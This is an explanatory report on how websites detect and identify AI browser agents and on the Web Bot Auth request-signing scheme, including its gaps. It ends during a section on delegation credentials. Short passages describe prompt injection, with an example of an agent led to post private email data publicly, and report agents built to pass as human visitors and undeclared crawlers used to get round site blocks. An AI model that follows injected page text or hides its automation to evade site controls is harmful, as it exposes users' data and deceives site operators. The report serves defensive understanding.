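# Browser agents and the websites they visit: identification, detection and sandboxing

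## What does a website see when a browser agent visits?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task a user has described in ordinary language, such as finding a cheap flight, booking a table or filling in a registration form. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it finishes or needs help. Researchers also call it a "browsing agent" or "web agent". Large companies now offer such agents to ordinary customers. Google launched one inside its Chrome browser in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome has about 7 million users, according to its store page, as cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

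Website operators have long sorted their visitors into humans and bots. A browser agent fits neither group well, because it is software acting for a person who wants, for example, to buy a ticket or book a table. How much an operator can learn about such a visitor depends on what data the browser sends to the site's server and on what the operator means by identifying someone.

### Crawlers, page fetchers and agents

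AI companies use several kinds of software to visit websites, and most of it does not operate a browser in this sense. OpenAI documents a crawler, GPTBot, which collects pages that may be used to train its models, and a fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which may retrieve a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. The *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, a large web-security company, lists Anthropic's close counterparts, ClaudeBot for crawling and Claude-User for fetching.

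GPTBot and ChatGPT-User both put their names in the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the visiting software. The visitor can set this text freely. A website can also detect a page fetcher by its limited activity. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) left general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity out of their main experiment because these typically retrieved a page with a bare request and ran none of its scripts, which made them trivial to detect. A browser agent, by contrast, loads the page in a full browser, runs its scripts and can click its buttons.

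Google lists Google-Agent among its "user-triggered fetchers", although it navigates the web and performs actions for users from Google's servers. This grouping affects how Google-Agent treats robots.txt, a file site operators use to ask automated visitors to keep away from certain pages. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore those rules because a user asked for the page. OpenAI likewise warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

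### How an agent works through a page

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how browser agents are usually built. A large language model plans, a set of tools lets it act on the browser, and a standing instruction from the provider governs how it behaves. The agent runs in a loop. It observes the current page, the model chooses an action such as "click this button" or "type this text", and ordinary software executes the action through a browser-automation library or Chrome's own remote-control interface. The loop then repeats with the changed page.

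The browser, not the model, contacts the website, and it sends the requests a browser normally sends. This makes an agent's visits harder to pick out than a crawler's.

Agents observe a page in three main ways, which Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, illustrate with current systems:

- From a screenshot. The computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google receive an image of the page and answer with mouse and keyboard actions. A button below the visible part of the page does not exist for such an agent until it scrolls.
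- From the page structure, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code (the Document Object Model, or DOM). Browser Use, an open-source agent, works this way. The tree can include text that lies off the screen or that a human visitor would never see.
- From the accessibility tree, a condensed description of buttons, links, headings and form fields that browsers prepare for aids such as screen readers. WebSurfer, part of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, relies on it.

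Many agents combine these methods. Kang and colleagues class Skyvern, another open-source agent, as a screenshot reader, but note that it also extracts a list of the page's interactive elements. The method matters to a site operator because it can be visible in the agent's behavior. One of Kang and colleagues' test pages hid a button until the pointer hovered over a panel, to test whether an agent would move the mouse to discover the button or take it straight from the code.

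What an agent reads also matters to the user, because it can influence what the agent does next. Prompt injection is text placed in a page or document that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The text may be invisible to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives the example of an instruction to take private information from someone's emails and post it on a public website.

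### Where the browser runs

A local agent acts in a browser on the user's machine. It can be an extension, such as Claude for Chrome, or a built-in feature, such as Chrome's auto browse. It can also be a separate program, such as Browser Use when run locally, which starts a browser and controls it from code. A cloud agent's browser runs on remote servers managed by the provider (the company or project that makes or runs the agent) or by a hosting company. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, includes a cloud browser.

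A local agent uses a browser on the user's machine, but its model may run elsewhere. TechSpot reports that when auto browse works in a user's Chrome, page interactions stream to Google's servers, where the Gemini models process them. A local browser may also lack access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that the Chrome extension can work on sites where the user is already signed in, whereas OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a second local browser that keeps its own separate state.

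Users may not be able to tell from a product's name whether its browser runs locally or remotely. Google tells users of auto browse that their browsing data may be in the local browser or in a remote one on a virtual machine, and Fayolle and colleagues tested Browser Use both locally and remotely. Products are also launched and discontinued quickly. Wang and colleagues tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which stopped working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI has since moved many of its features into the Chrome extension.

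The choice of deployment also affects what a misled agent can damage. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, accounts, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, runs on a virtual computer, separate from the open tabs, cookies and saved passwords on the user's own machine, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. This separation does not protect accounts the user signs in to within the cloud browser.

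### One train ticket, bought twice

Suppose a user wants a train from Lyon to Paris on Friday morning for no more than 60 euros. Google's auto browse, a local agent, opens a tab in the user's own Chrome, where the user is still signed in to the railway's site. It enters the stations and the date, reads the results and selects a train. It then stops, because Google designed it to ask for confirmation or hand over to the user before a purchase, according to the company's *The new era of browsing*.

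A cloud agent goes through the same pages in a browser that has never visited the railway's site. The user has to sign in within that browser, through a secure form and any two-factor steps, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The password goes directly to the cloud browser, and the model does not receive it. Notebookcheck reports that the user must then confirm each booking and payment individually.

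In both cases the signals reach the railway in the same order.

1. The IP address comes with the very first packet and indicates the network and rough location of the visitor. The local agent uses the user's own home or office connection. The cloud agent may connect from a data centre, as ChatGPT's agent did in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, or through a residential proxy, a service that relays traffic through household connections.

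2. Next, the browser opens an encrypted connection. Its opening message travels unencrypted and lists the encryption methods and options that the browser supports. A TLS fingerprint is a summary of this message (JA4 is a common format), and it often reveals the networking software. It can separate a simple script from Chrome, but both ticket buyers are using real browsers.

3. Request headers follow, once the connection is open. They include the user-agent string, the preferred language and any cookies. The local agent's request carries the user's existing cookies, so the railway recognises the account at once. The cloud agent's first request has none, though its browser can stay signed in for later tasks.

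4. After the page loads, its scripts can read attributes of the browser and the machine. A browser fingerprint is the combination of these attributes, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and processor count. For the local agent they describe the user's real laptop, and for the cloud agent a rented virtual machine.

5. Last come the events on the page: key presses, pointer movements, clicks, scrolling and changes to form fields. Their pattern makes up a behavioural fingerprint. Here the local agent finally differs from its user, because software now produces the events.

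The order in which signals arrive limits what an operator can do with each one. An operator deciding whether to deliver the first page can use only the visitor's IP address, connection and headers. Behavioural data comes later, and only if the operator has installed a script to record it. Kang and colleagues' script held events in memory and usually sent them when the visitor left the page or hid the tab, to avoid disturbing their measurements of network traffic. A railway that wanted to intervene before a visitor paid for a ticket would have to collect the events sooner.

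When a site uses a delivery network such as Cloudflare's, the browser's encrypted connection ends at that network, and the site's own server receives what the network passes on. The programmer Simon Willison encountered this when he logged a visit by ChatGPT's agent to his website in August 2025. In the request he published in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025), the visitor's address appears in headers that intermediaries had added.

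The 60-euro limit, the model's reasoning and the user's "yes, buy it" pass between the user and the provider, so the railway's site doesn't receive them. It receives a click on the payment button.

### Six questions under one word

For a website, identifying a visitor can mean finding out any of at least six things: whether the visitor is automated, which product it is, which provider runs it, which user it is acting for, with what permission, and for what purpose. The answers come from different sources, and a good answer to one question may not answer the others.

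An automated visitor can identify itself in its request, as Google-Agent does in effect by naming itself in its user-agent string. Any visitor can include or omit such a declaration, which is unproven, and many agents omit it. The website's operator then has to infer automation from fingerprints, which yields only a probability. Standard headers do not settle the question. Browsers attach one header to page visits triggered by a user's action, but the ChatGPT agent request that Willison captured also carried it, although software had started the visit.

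The provider is the easiest of the six to prove. The user-agent string in Willison's capture was that of ordinary Chrome on a Mac (a second header gave the platform as Linux), and he at first suspected that the agent was hiding. Then he noticed a cryptographic signature and an address at chatgpt.com. A site can check such a signature against the signer's published key. OpenAI signs its current cloud browser's requests in the same way, following Web Bot Auth, an effort at the internet standards body IETF to standardise signed requests for automated traffic. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes the benefit as a move from "easily spoofed headers to a verified identity". However, a missing signature proves nothing, and an open-source agent on a private laptop may have no company behind it to vouch for its visits.

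Proving which company runs an agent does not quite prove which of its products is visiting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists the same signing address that Willison found a year earlier on an older product. It also notes that Cloudflare and Akamai, another delivery company, still recognise the new browser under the old agent's name. Knowing the provider may be enough for the railway. An operator who wanted to admit one OpenAI product and refuse another would need a more specific label, which a request could easily carry.

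Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", its term for bots that end users can control, as opposed to bots that their operators control directly. The railway can tell from the signature that OpenAI's system sent the request, but not which of OpenAI's customers set the task. In practice it learns who the customer is when somebody signs in, as it does with human visitors. But a sign-in identifies only an account, and an agent with the user's cookies looks like the account holder.

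The website therefore learns almost nothing about what the user has permitted. In Willison's capture, the signature covers the site's name, the type of request, the path of the page, the signer's address, and creation and expiry times one hour apart. A request could in principle carry a record of that permission, such as a signed statement that this customer approved one ticket for up to 60 euros. The railway would then have to trust the provider's account of what the customer agreed to, or ask the customer directly.

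An agent's purpose is even harder for a website to determine, and better engineering would help only so far. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by a company that sells bot detection, reproduces a sample of the key file that OpenAI publishes, in which the purpose field is set to "ai". Even if the entry were more informative, a signature on it would prove only who made the statement, not whether it was true. A traveller's agent looking up Friday's fares and a competitor's agent copying them can send the railway exactly the same request.

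## Do browser agents say what they are?

A browser agent could show websites that it is automated by naming itself in every request, as the crawlers and page fetchers of the large AI companies do. Browser agents do this much less often, at least according to public documentation. The main survey evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined what the developers of 30 prominent AI agents had made public about their products.

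### What the AI Agent Index covers

Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidate products. To qualify, a product had to act with little supervision, be open to the public, work without software engineering, and either attract wide interest or come from a significant company. The researchers filled in 45 fields, from price to safety testing, for each of the 30 products that qualified. Seven researchers divided the fields by expertise, and a second annotator reviewed every entry.

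The AI Agent Index is based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and involved no tests of how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Just under a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. According to its *Further Details*, the Index is a snapshot of 31 December 2025, so it predates auto browse in Chrome.

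The AI Agent Index website lists five products under "browser": Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent. A reader looking for browser agents could miss ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use, which both operate a web browser, because the website lists them under "chat" and "enterprise" respectively.

### Telling people and telling servers

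In the Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default disclosure, but this is weaker evidence about whether agents identify themselves to websites than it seems. The Index has two fields on identification. One covers whether an agent tells people other than its user that it is an AI, and whether it watermarks the media it generates. The other covers technical marks that a server could check, such as user-agent strings, IP ranges and signatures. Staufer and colleagues give the figure of 21 alongside their findings on watermarks and on businesses' duty to inform their customers, so it appears to rest mainly on the first field.

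An agent can identify itself to a website's server without identifying itself to the people who read its messages. For example, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and a shop's server can verify the signature. But if the agent types a message into the shop's contact form, the employee who reads it doesn't see the signature.

Three other counts bear more directly on what a site can learn:

- Seven of the 30 products publish stable user-agent strings and IP ranges.
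- Six explicitly use strings like Chrome's together with home or local connections, and so resemble human visitors.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests.

If no product is in both of the first two groups, 17 are in neither, and operators have little public information to identify them with.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts the second count more strongly, saying that at least six agents use code and IP addresses "designed to mimic human browsing behaviour and bypass anti-bot protections". "Designed to" implies intent, which the technical facts alone do not establish. Any local agent that works in a Chromium browser on a home connection will resemble its user unless someone marks it as an agent. Some companies, however, advertise that intent.

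### "None found" and "None"

Staufer and colleagues summarise the 21 cases by writing that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default. Their notation is more careful. Annotators wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry has "None" for actions that require the user's approval and "None found" for identification.

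An agent that identified itself in every request, but whose developer never documented this, would receive the same "None found" as an agent that never identified itself. Telling the two apart would require a record of their requests. Documentation can also describe better behaviour than a company's bots show in practice. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for its crawler and its page fetcher, yet Cloudflare reported that the company also ran undeclared crawlers under generic strings to get round blocks. Anthropic states that its bots honour robots.txt, but Staufer and colleagues cite outside reports that the bots sometimes appeared to ignore a site's wishes until new rules had propagated.

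For five browser agents there is more to go on than a missing document, though the quality of the evidence varies.

- **Comet.** Perplexity's browser has no published user-agent string that the annotators could find. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry cites third-party accounts that it sends the same string as Chrome, and adds that its requests appear to come from the user's home address. Amazon alleges the same about the string in a complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork.
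- **Opera Neon.** The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry relies on public databases of user-agent strings, which show Neon sending regular browser strings that do not set it apart. The feature that acts on web pages runs locally, in the user's own browser.
- **ChatGPT Atlas.** Willison (2025) checked the string himself in October 2025 and found it identical to the one from the latest Chrome on his Mac. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page advised developers to label buttons and forms as they would for screen readers, so that the agent could use them. It offered no way to recognise the agent.
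- **ChatGPT Agent.** The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records the combination that Willison captured, a signature beside a generic string like Chrome's.
- **Browser Use.** The company describes its infrastructure as "stealth by default" and promises to browse "like a human". Here "None found" understates the case, since the company sells the absence of disclosure as a feature.

### The user-agent string

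A user-agent string identifies an agent only if the provider chooses a distinctive one. In May 2025 Willison recorded the string of Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher. It opens with the same boilerplate as a browser's string, followed by the fetcher's name, a version number and a contact address. Site operators can search their server logs for that name, but Atlas's string had no distinctive name to search for.

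A browser agent may send Chrome's user-agent string for compatibility rather than disguise. Websites have long used the string to decide how to treat different browsers. Willison noted in 2009 that Opera 10 would give its version as 9.80 because of badly written scripts that read the string. A company that builds a browser on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, has a similar reason to keep Chrome's string, because sites are then likely to serve it the same pages they serve Chrome. Whatever the motive, a site operator can't use that string to tell the agent from Chrome.

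The opposite error is just as easy. Any scraper can call itself Claude-User, and an operator who trusts the name will let it in.

### Published IP ranges

A visitor can put any name in a request, but it has to use an IP address where it can receive the reply. If a request carries the name of a provider's fetcher, the site operator can therefore check the address against a list of the provider's addresses and treat the visitor as an impostor if the address is not listed.

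This works only for providers that have their own addresses. At the time of the Index, Anthropic said it published no fixed ranges because its bots used the public addresses of its service providers. Many cloud agents have the same problem. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes agents that use remote browsers from Cloudflare or from companies such as Browserbase and Anchor Browser. An address in one of those ranges identifies the company that supplied the browser, but not whose agent was using it. TollBit, which sells publishers services for handling AI traffic, reported in 2025 that such rented browsers typically present themselves as standard Chromium.

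A published list of IP addresses is no use for identifying a local agent. Comet's requests come from the customer's home connection, and Perplexity could not publish its customers' addresses. Even if it did, the list would also match those customers whenever they browsed for themselves. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), an early draft of the signing scheme, criticizes both IP lists and user-agent strings on security, scalability and manageability, and proposes signed requests instead.

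### Robots.txt

A robots.txt file names a piece of software and lists the paths it should avoid. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) gives an example of a two-line request for GPTBot to stay away from an entire site. The request works only if GPTBot fetches the file, finds its own name and complies, because the file can't block visitors that ignore it.

Calvano cites data from July 2025 in which 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction. But the format is designed for visitors that have a known name and check the file before reading anything else, as a well-behaved crawler does. An ordinary browser does not check it when a person clicks a link, and a browser agent that inherits the browser's behaviour will not either. If the agent also has no published name, the operator can only write a rule for all automated visitors and hope that the provider counts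 its agent among them.

Providers disagree about whether browser agents should follow robots.txt. For six of the 30 products in the Index, the company explicitly states that its crawlers respect robots.txt. Sixteen have no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to distinguish people from software) or methods of access. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and that it therefore falls outside rules for crawlers.

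A crawler rule can also apply to part of a browser agent's activity. When a site disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI kept the site's pages out of its training data, even if it acquired them through a user's session in Atlas. The rule governed what OpenAI did with the pages afterwards, but was not a request for the agent to stay away.

### Bot directories

Several companies publish directories of automated visitors, listing their names, user-agent strings and verification methods, so that website operators do not have to research each one themselves. However, entries for browser agents can conflict.

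Two sources disagree about how ChatGPT agent identifies itself and whether it follows robots.txt. In *What is ChatGPT Agent?*, Known Agents gives "Mozilla/5.0" as an example of its user-agent string, which is how nearly every browser's string begins, and does not expect the agent to follow robots.txt. In *ChatGPT agent*, last checked in June 2026, Botcrawl classifies it as a crawler, gives its string as "chatgpt-agent" and answers "Yes" for robots.txt. Botcrawl marks its confidence as high.

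The request that Willison captured matches Known Agents' description of the string, and an operator who searched the logs for "chatgpt-agent" would have missed it. Cloudflare uses "chatgpt-agent" as its own tag for the product, and Botcrawl may have taken its pattern from that tag.

In *What is ChatGPT-User?*, Known Agents expects OpenAI's page fetcher to follow robots.txt. This is doubtful, because OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to the fetcher.

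Directories recognise ChatGPT Work's cloud browser under different old names. OpenAI tells Cloudflare's customers to search for "ChatGPT Operator", a research preview that OpenAI had scheduled for retirement in August 2025. Vercel, a hosting company, recognises the same traffic as "chatgpt-operator", and the security company HUMAN recognises it as "ChatGPT Agent". These entries work because each company checks the traffic's signature automatically. A directory cannot recognise an agent that sends neither a signature nor a distinctive name.

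### Providers' practice in late 2026

The table separates crawlers and page fetchers from browser agents as of October 2026. The last column dates the evidence, some of which is older. Two entries draw on further sources. Elimelech writes in *web-bot-auth* that Google is experimenting with signed requests for Google-Agent. Browser Use's website now defines its main product as a browser that websites treat as a person.

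| Provider | Software | Type | How it appears to a site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot | Crawlers | Under their own names, which sites can address in robots.txt | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Page fetcher | Under its own name | Known Agents, undated |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Cloud agent | With signed requests | OpenAI, August 2026 |
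| OpenAI | ChatGPT extension | Local agent | As the user's own Chrome, unless OpenAI adds a mark | Inference from the design |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User | Crawlers and page fetcher | Under their own names; no fixed IP ranges | Staufer and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | Local agent | As the user's own Chrome, unless Anthropic adds a mark | Inference from the design |
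| Google | Google-Agent | Cloud agent, which Google lists as a fetcher | Under its own name; signatures experimental | Google's documentation and Elimelech, 2026 |
| Google | Auto browse, when local | Local agent | As the user's own Chrome, unless Google adds a mark | Inference from the design |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot, Perplexity-User | Crawler and page fetcher | Under published names; Cloudflare also reported undeclared crawlers | Staufer and colleagues, December 2025 |
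| Perplexity | Comet | Local agent | Reportedly with Chrome's string, from the user's connection | AI Agent Index, December 2025 |
| Manus | Manus | Browser agent | Without a documented signature | Staufer and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Browser Use | Hosted browsers | Cloud agent | As a human visitor, by design | Browser Use, 2026 |

The entry for Manus is based on the finding that ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. Manus may identify itself in some other way, or may have started signing requests since then.

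Three of the entries are inferences from the fact that the user's own browser sends the requests. These requests don't identify the agent by default, but a provider could still mark them, for instance by adding its own header while the agent is in control.

Crawlers and fetchers mostly use names that their providers publish. Among browser agents, OpenAI's cloud browser and Google-Agent identify themselves most clearly, and both run on remote servers. Browser Use's hosted browsers also run remotely, but they do not identify themselves openly. OpenAI and Google each also offer a local agent, so a site operator who recognises one of a company's agents may not recognise the other.

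## How can an agent prove which company runs it?

Web Bot Auth lets a provider prove that a request came from its own systems by signing the request with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can put OpenAI's name in a user-agent string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of the scheme. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

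Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard the IETF published in February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth adds rules for how a site finds the signer's key and what a signature must cover at minimum.

### How signing works

A signing key comes as a pair of linked numbers. The provider uses the private key to produce signatures and keeps it secret. The public key can only check signatures, so the provider can publish it.

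1. The provider creates the pair and puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. OpenAI keeps its directory on chatgpt.com. Because the path is the same on every domain, a site can find a provider's key without any earlier contact between the two.
2. When the agent is about to request a page, the provider's software collects certain parts of the request, such as the site's name and the page's path, and adds a time limit. It signs the resulting text with the private key.
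3. The request goes out with three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the provider's address, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers and on what conditions, and Signature holds the signature itself.
4. The site fetches the key directory from the address in Signature-Agent and picks out the right key. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. The site rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks it against the signature. If anyone has altered a covered part on the way, the check fails.

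Sometimes the site cannot finish the check, for example because the provider's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified" rather than treat it as genuine or forged.

A signature also lets an agent keep Chrome's user-agent string for compatibility and still be recognisable, as ChatGPT's agent was in the request Willison captured in August 2025.

### One signed request

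Suppose a cloud agent is looking for a Friday train from Lyon to Paris. Its provider publishes keys at agent.example, and the railway's site is rail.example. At nine in the morning, the agent requests the search page, with the stations and date at the end of the URL. The request might carry the following signature data.

| Header | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Shows the railway where to find the public key |
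| Signature-Input: covered components | The site's name (rail.example), the method (GET, a request to read a page), the path (/search) and the Signature-Agent entry | Lists the parts of the request that the signature protects |
| Signature-Input: created and expires | 09:00 and 09:05 | Limits how long the signature is valid |
| Signature-Input: key identifier | A short code computed from the public key | Picks one key from the directory |
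| Signature-Input: nonce | A random string | Lets the railway notice a second use |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as belonging to this scheme |
| Signature | A string of apparently random characters | The signature itself |

If somebody gets hold of this request and sends it to a hotel's site, the check fails because the site's name no longer matches. For the same reason, a dishonest shop cannot take the signature from an agent's visit and use it to pose as that agent at the railway. The railway also stops accepting the original request's signature after 09:05.

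Before 09:05, an exact copy will pass at rail.example unless the railway keeps track of nonces. A copier could also change anything the signature does not cover. Here that includes the stations and the date, because the path component leaves out the part of the address after the question mark. The provider could sign the full address instead, but then an intermediary would break the signature if it reordered the search terms. Meunier and Major suggest signing individual search terms as the sturdier choice.

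They require a signature to cover only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. A signature that covers only these works for any page and any action on that site until it expires, and they recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signature in Willison's capture covered more than the minimum and was valid for one hour.

The signature can also leave out the details of a purchase. When an agent presses "buy", the browser usually sends the passenger's name and the chosen fare in the body of the request, which none of the standard components covers. To cover it, the provider has to add a digest of the body, a short code that changes if the content changes, and sign that. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests have no body and computing a digest would slow down those that do. Willison's capture listed no digest.

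The risk of someone copying a signature depends on who can see the signed request. Dennis Jackson argued on the IETF's mailing list in April 2025 that, over an encrypted connection, only parties the site already trusts should see the signature. Meunier (2025) agreed that encryption reduces the risk, and left the nonce optional. The people best placed to copy a signature are therefore those with access to the site's logs or its delivery network.

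A nonce helps only if the site keeps track of the nonces it has seen. The railway would have to store each one until its signature expired and share the record among all its servers. It would also have to check and store each nonce in a single step, so that two requests with the same nonce arriving together could not both pass.

Theft of the private key is more serious because the thief can sign new requests. The provider can delete the matching public key from its directory, but it can't alert sites that hold a copy. With Meunier and Major's sample directory, sites can treat a copy as current for a day, so a stolen key could keep working for that long. Replacing keys regularly limits the damage. In the sample of OpenAI's directory that Castle reproduced, the key in Willison's capture was due to expire on 8 August 2025, four days after he recorded the request.

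### From a key to a company

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. To identify the company, the site operator must also know who owns that address. Most operators know that chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI, for example. A signature from an unfamiliar address is equally valid, but it only lets the operator recognize the same party if it returns under that address. A provider with a bad reputation can avoid being recognized by setting up a new one.

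A site that checks signatures carelessly can credit a request to the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example, and the railway stores it after an earlier visit. The attacker then signs a request with that key but writes chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header. If the railway looks up keys by their identifier alone, it will find the stored key, accept the signature and record a visit from OpenAI. OpenAI could not detect this, because the railway never contacts OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

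A signature from a rented remote browser, like its IP address, may identify only the hosting company, not the customer whose agent is using it. Meunier and Major therefore allow two signatures on one request. The customer's agent signs first, and the remote browser adds a signature that covers the agent's. The site can then see both signers' addresses, but the two signatures do not show that the customer authorised the browser to act.

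A valid signature also doesn't show who the user is, what the user allowed or whether the agent is behaving well. If a prompt injection on a hotel page tricks a cloud agent into making a booking, the booking request still carries a valid signature. The project's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for what bots intend, and tracking their reputations.

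A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets providers describe themselves in more detail. It defines a signature agent card, a file that can list an agent's name, a contact address, its expected user-agent string, the robots.txt rules it follows, its purpose and its likely request rate. Almost every field is optional. The field for what triggers a visit offers only two values, "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. An agent that buys train tickets would presumably count as a fetcher, as would software that only reads a page.

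Sites could collect these cards through registries, which are plain lists of addresses that anyone can host on GitHub or a file server. A card is still the provider's own unverified description of itself.

### From a draft to a standard

Web Bot Auth is in use, but it is not yet a standard. Meunier published the first two drafts on 15 April 2025, one for the key directory and one for the signing scheme. The IETF formed a working group that October and gave it until April 2026 to send finished specifications for approval, according to its *WG Action* notice.

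The group fell behind almost immediately. At its November meeting in Montréal, several participants asked what problem the drafts were supposed to solve (IETF, 2025). The chairs dropped the planned technical sessions, and one chair, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun". When the group met online in April 2026, the month of its deadline, its agenda was still largely about use cases (IETF, 2026).

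In August 2026 Meunier and Major merged the two original drafts into one. The working group adopted it on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page. Adoption means the group will work from this text, which it can still change or abandon. The September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

### Who signs and who checks

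Companies are already signing their agents' requests, although the standard isn't final. Among providers of browser agents, OpenAI has the longest public record of doing so. Its agent was signing requests in August 2025, and OpenAI now documents the same three headers for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. It gives the Signature-Agent value as a bare address, as in earlier drafts of the standard. Meunier and Major now require a labelled entry but let sites accept the older form.

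Google is at an earlier stage with signing. It introduced the name Google-Agent on 20 March 2026 and added instructions for checking signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google still calls the signing experimental and signs only "a subset" of Google-Agent's requests, using the identity agent.bot.goog. A site that rejected every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name would therefore block some genuine ones.

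Amazon may be the third large signer. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026) states that the browser in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for developers who build agents, signs its requests by default. Lumar's source for this is another company's website, not Amazon's documentation. Lumar rates Web Bot Auth as "early production" and still niche on the open web.

Large intermediaries do most of the checking. Lumar lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as companies that verify signatures, and Cloudflare marks ChatGPT agent as verified in its bot directory. Customers of these companies may be able to recognise signed agents just by changing a setting.

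A site can also check an agent's signatures itself. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets online, built a check for ChatGPT Agent's signatures into its gateway, the server that receives incoming requests first. Its engineers warn of several small errors that make genuine signatures fail, such as including the search terms in the path, adding a second set of quotation marks, or assuming that the signed components always come in the same order. They found mismatches by running real requests from the agent through Cloudflare's open-source library and comparing the results.

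### Unsigned requests and local agents

Hardly any web traffic is signed, so a site that receives an unsigned request has, in Meunier and Major's words, "learned nothing about the sender". People do not sign their requests, but neither do most browser agents, and scrapers that want to avoid recognition have reason not to. An operator who counted all unsigned visitors as human would therefore include these agents and scrapers.

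A site can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. But a person's ordinary browser has no key to sign with, so a site that required signatures for every request would shut out its human visitors. To find agents that do not sign, site operators have to look for evidence in the connection, the browser and the visitor's behaviour.

Local agents are the hardest to bring into the scheme because their signing keys are hard to keep secret. A cloud agent's private key can stay on servers that only the provider controls, but anything the provider ships inside an extension ends up on a machine that the user controls. Signing requests in a browser on the user's machine is technically easy, and Meunier's first demonstration in April 2025 used a Chrome extension as the signing client.

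Suppose OpenAI put the same private key in every copy of its Chrome extension. Any user could extract the key, and a scraper could then use it to sign requests as OpenAI. To stop this, OpenAI would have to replace the key in every copy, and legitimate agents would also fail the signature check until their users installed the update.

Giving each copy its own key would limit the damage from a leak. But OpenAI's directory would then need millions of entries, and Meunier and Major advise sites to cap the number of keys they accept from one directory. A permanent key for each copy would also let sites follow a user from one site to the next, as a tracking cookie does. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to a specific person for this reason.

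OpenAI could instead keep the key on its servers and have the extension get a signature from them before each request. This would protect the key, but it would add a delay and reveal to OpenAI which sites and pages the agent requests. It still would not show that the agent made the request, because a user could write a script that gets signatures in the same way. Storing the key in a security chip has a similar limit, because the chip prevents copying but will sign for any software on the machine that has access to it.

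Short-lived certificates may be a better compromise. Pauly (2026) invited another IETF group to adopt a proposal for a header called Signature-Key, which would carry key information in the request. Its options include pseudonymous keys, certificate chains and signed tokens that delegate authority to another key. A provider could use such a token to vouch for a temporary key on a user's machine without listing that key in its directory. The user could still misuse the key, but only until it expired.

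### Proving what the user allowed

Before selling a ticket to an agent, the railway may care more about whether the customer agreed to the purchase than about which company runs the agent. A delegation credential is a signed statement that a specific user has allowed a specific agent to do a specific thing. For the Lyon train, it might list the customer's account, the agent's key, the 60-euro limit and an expiry time on Friday morning.

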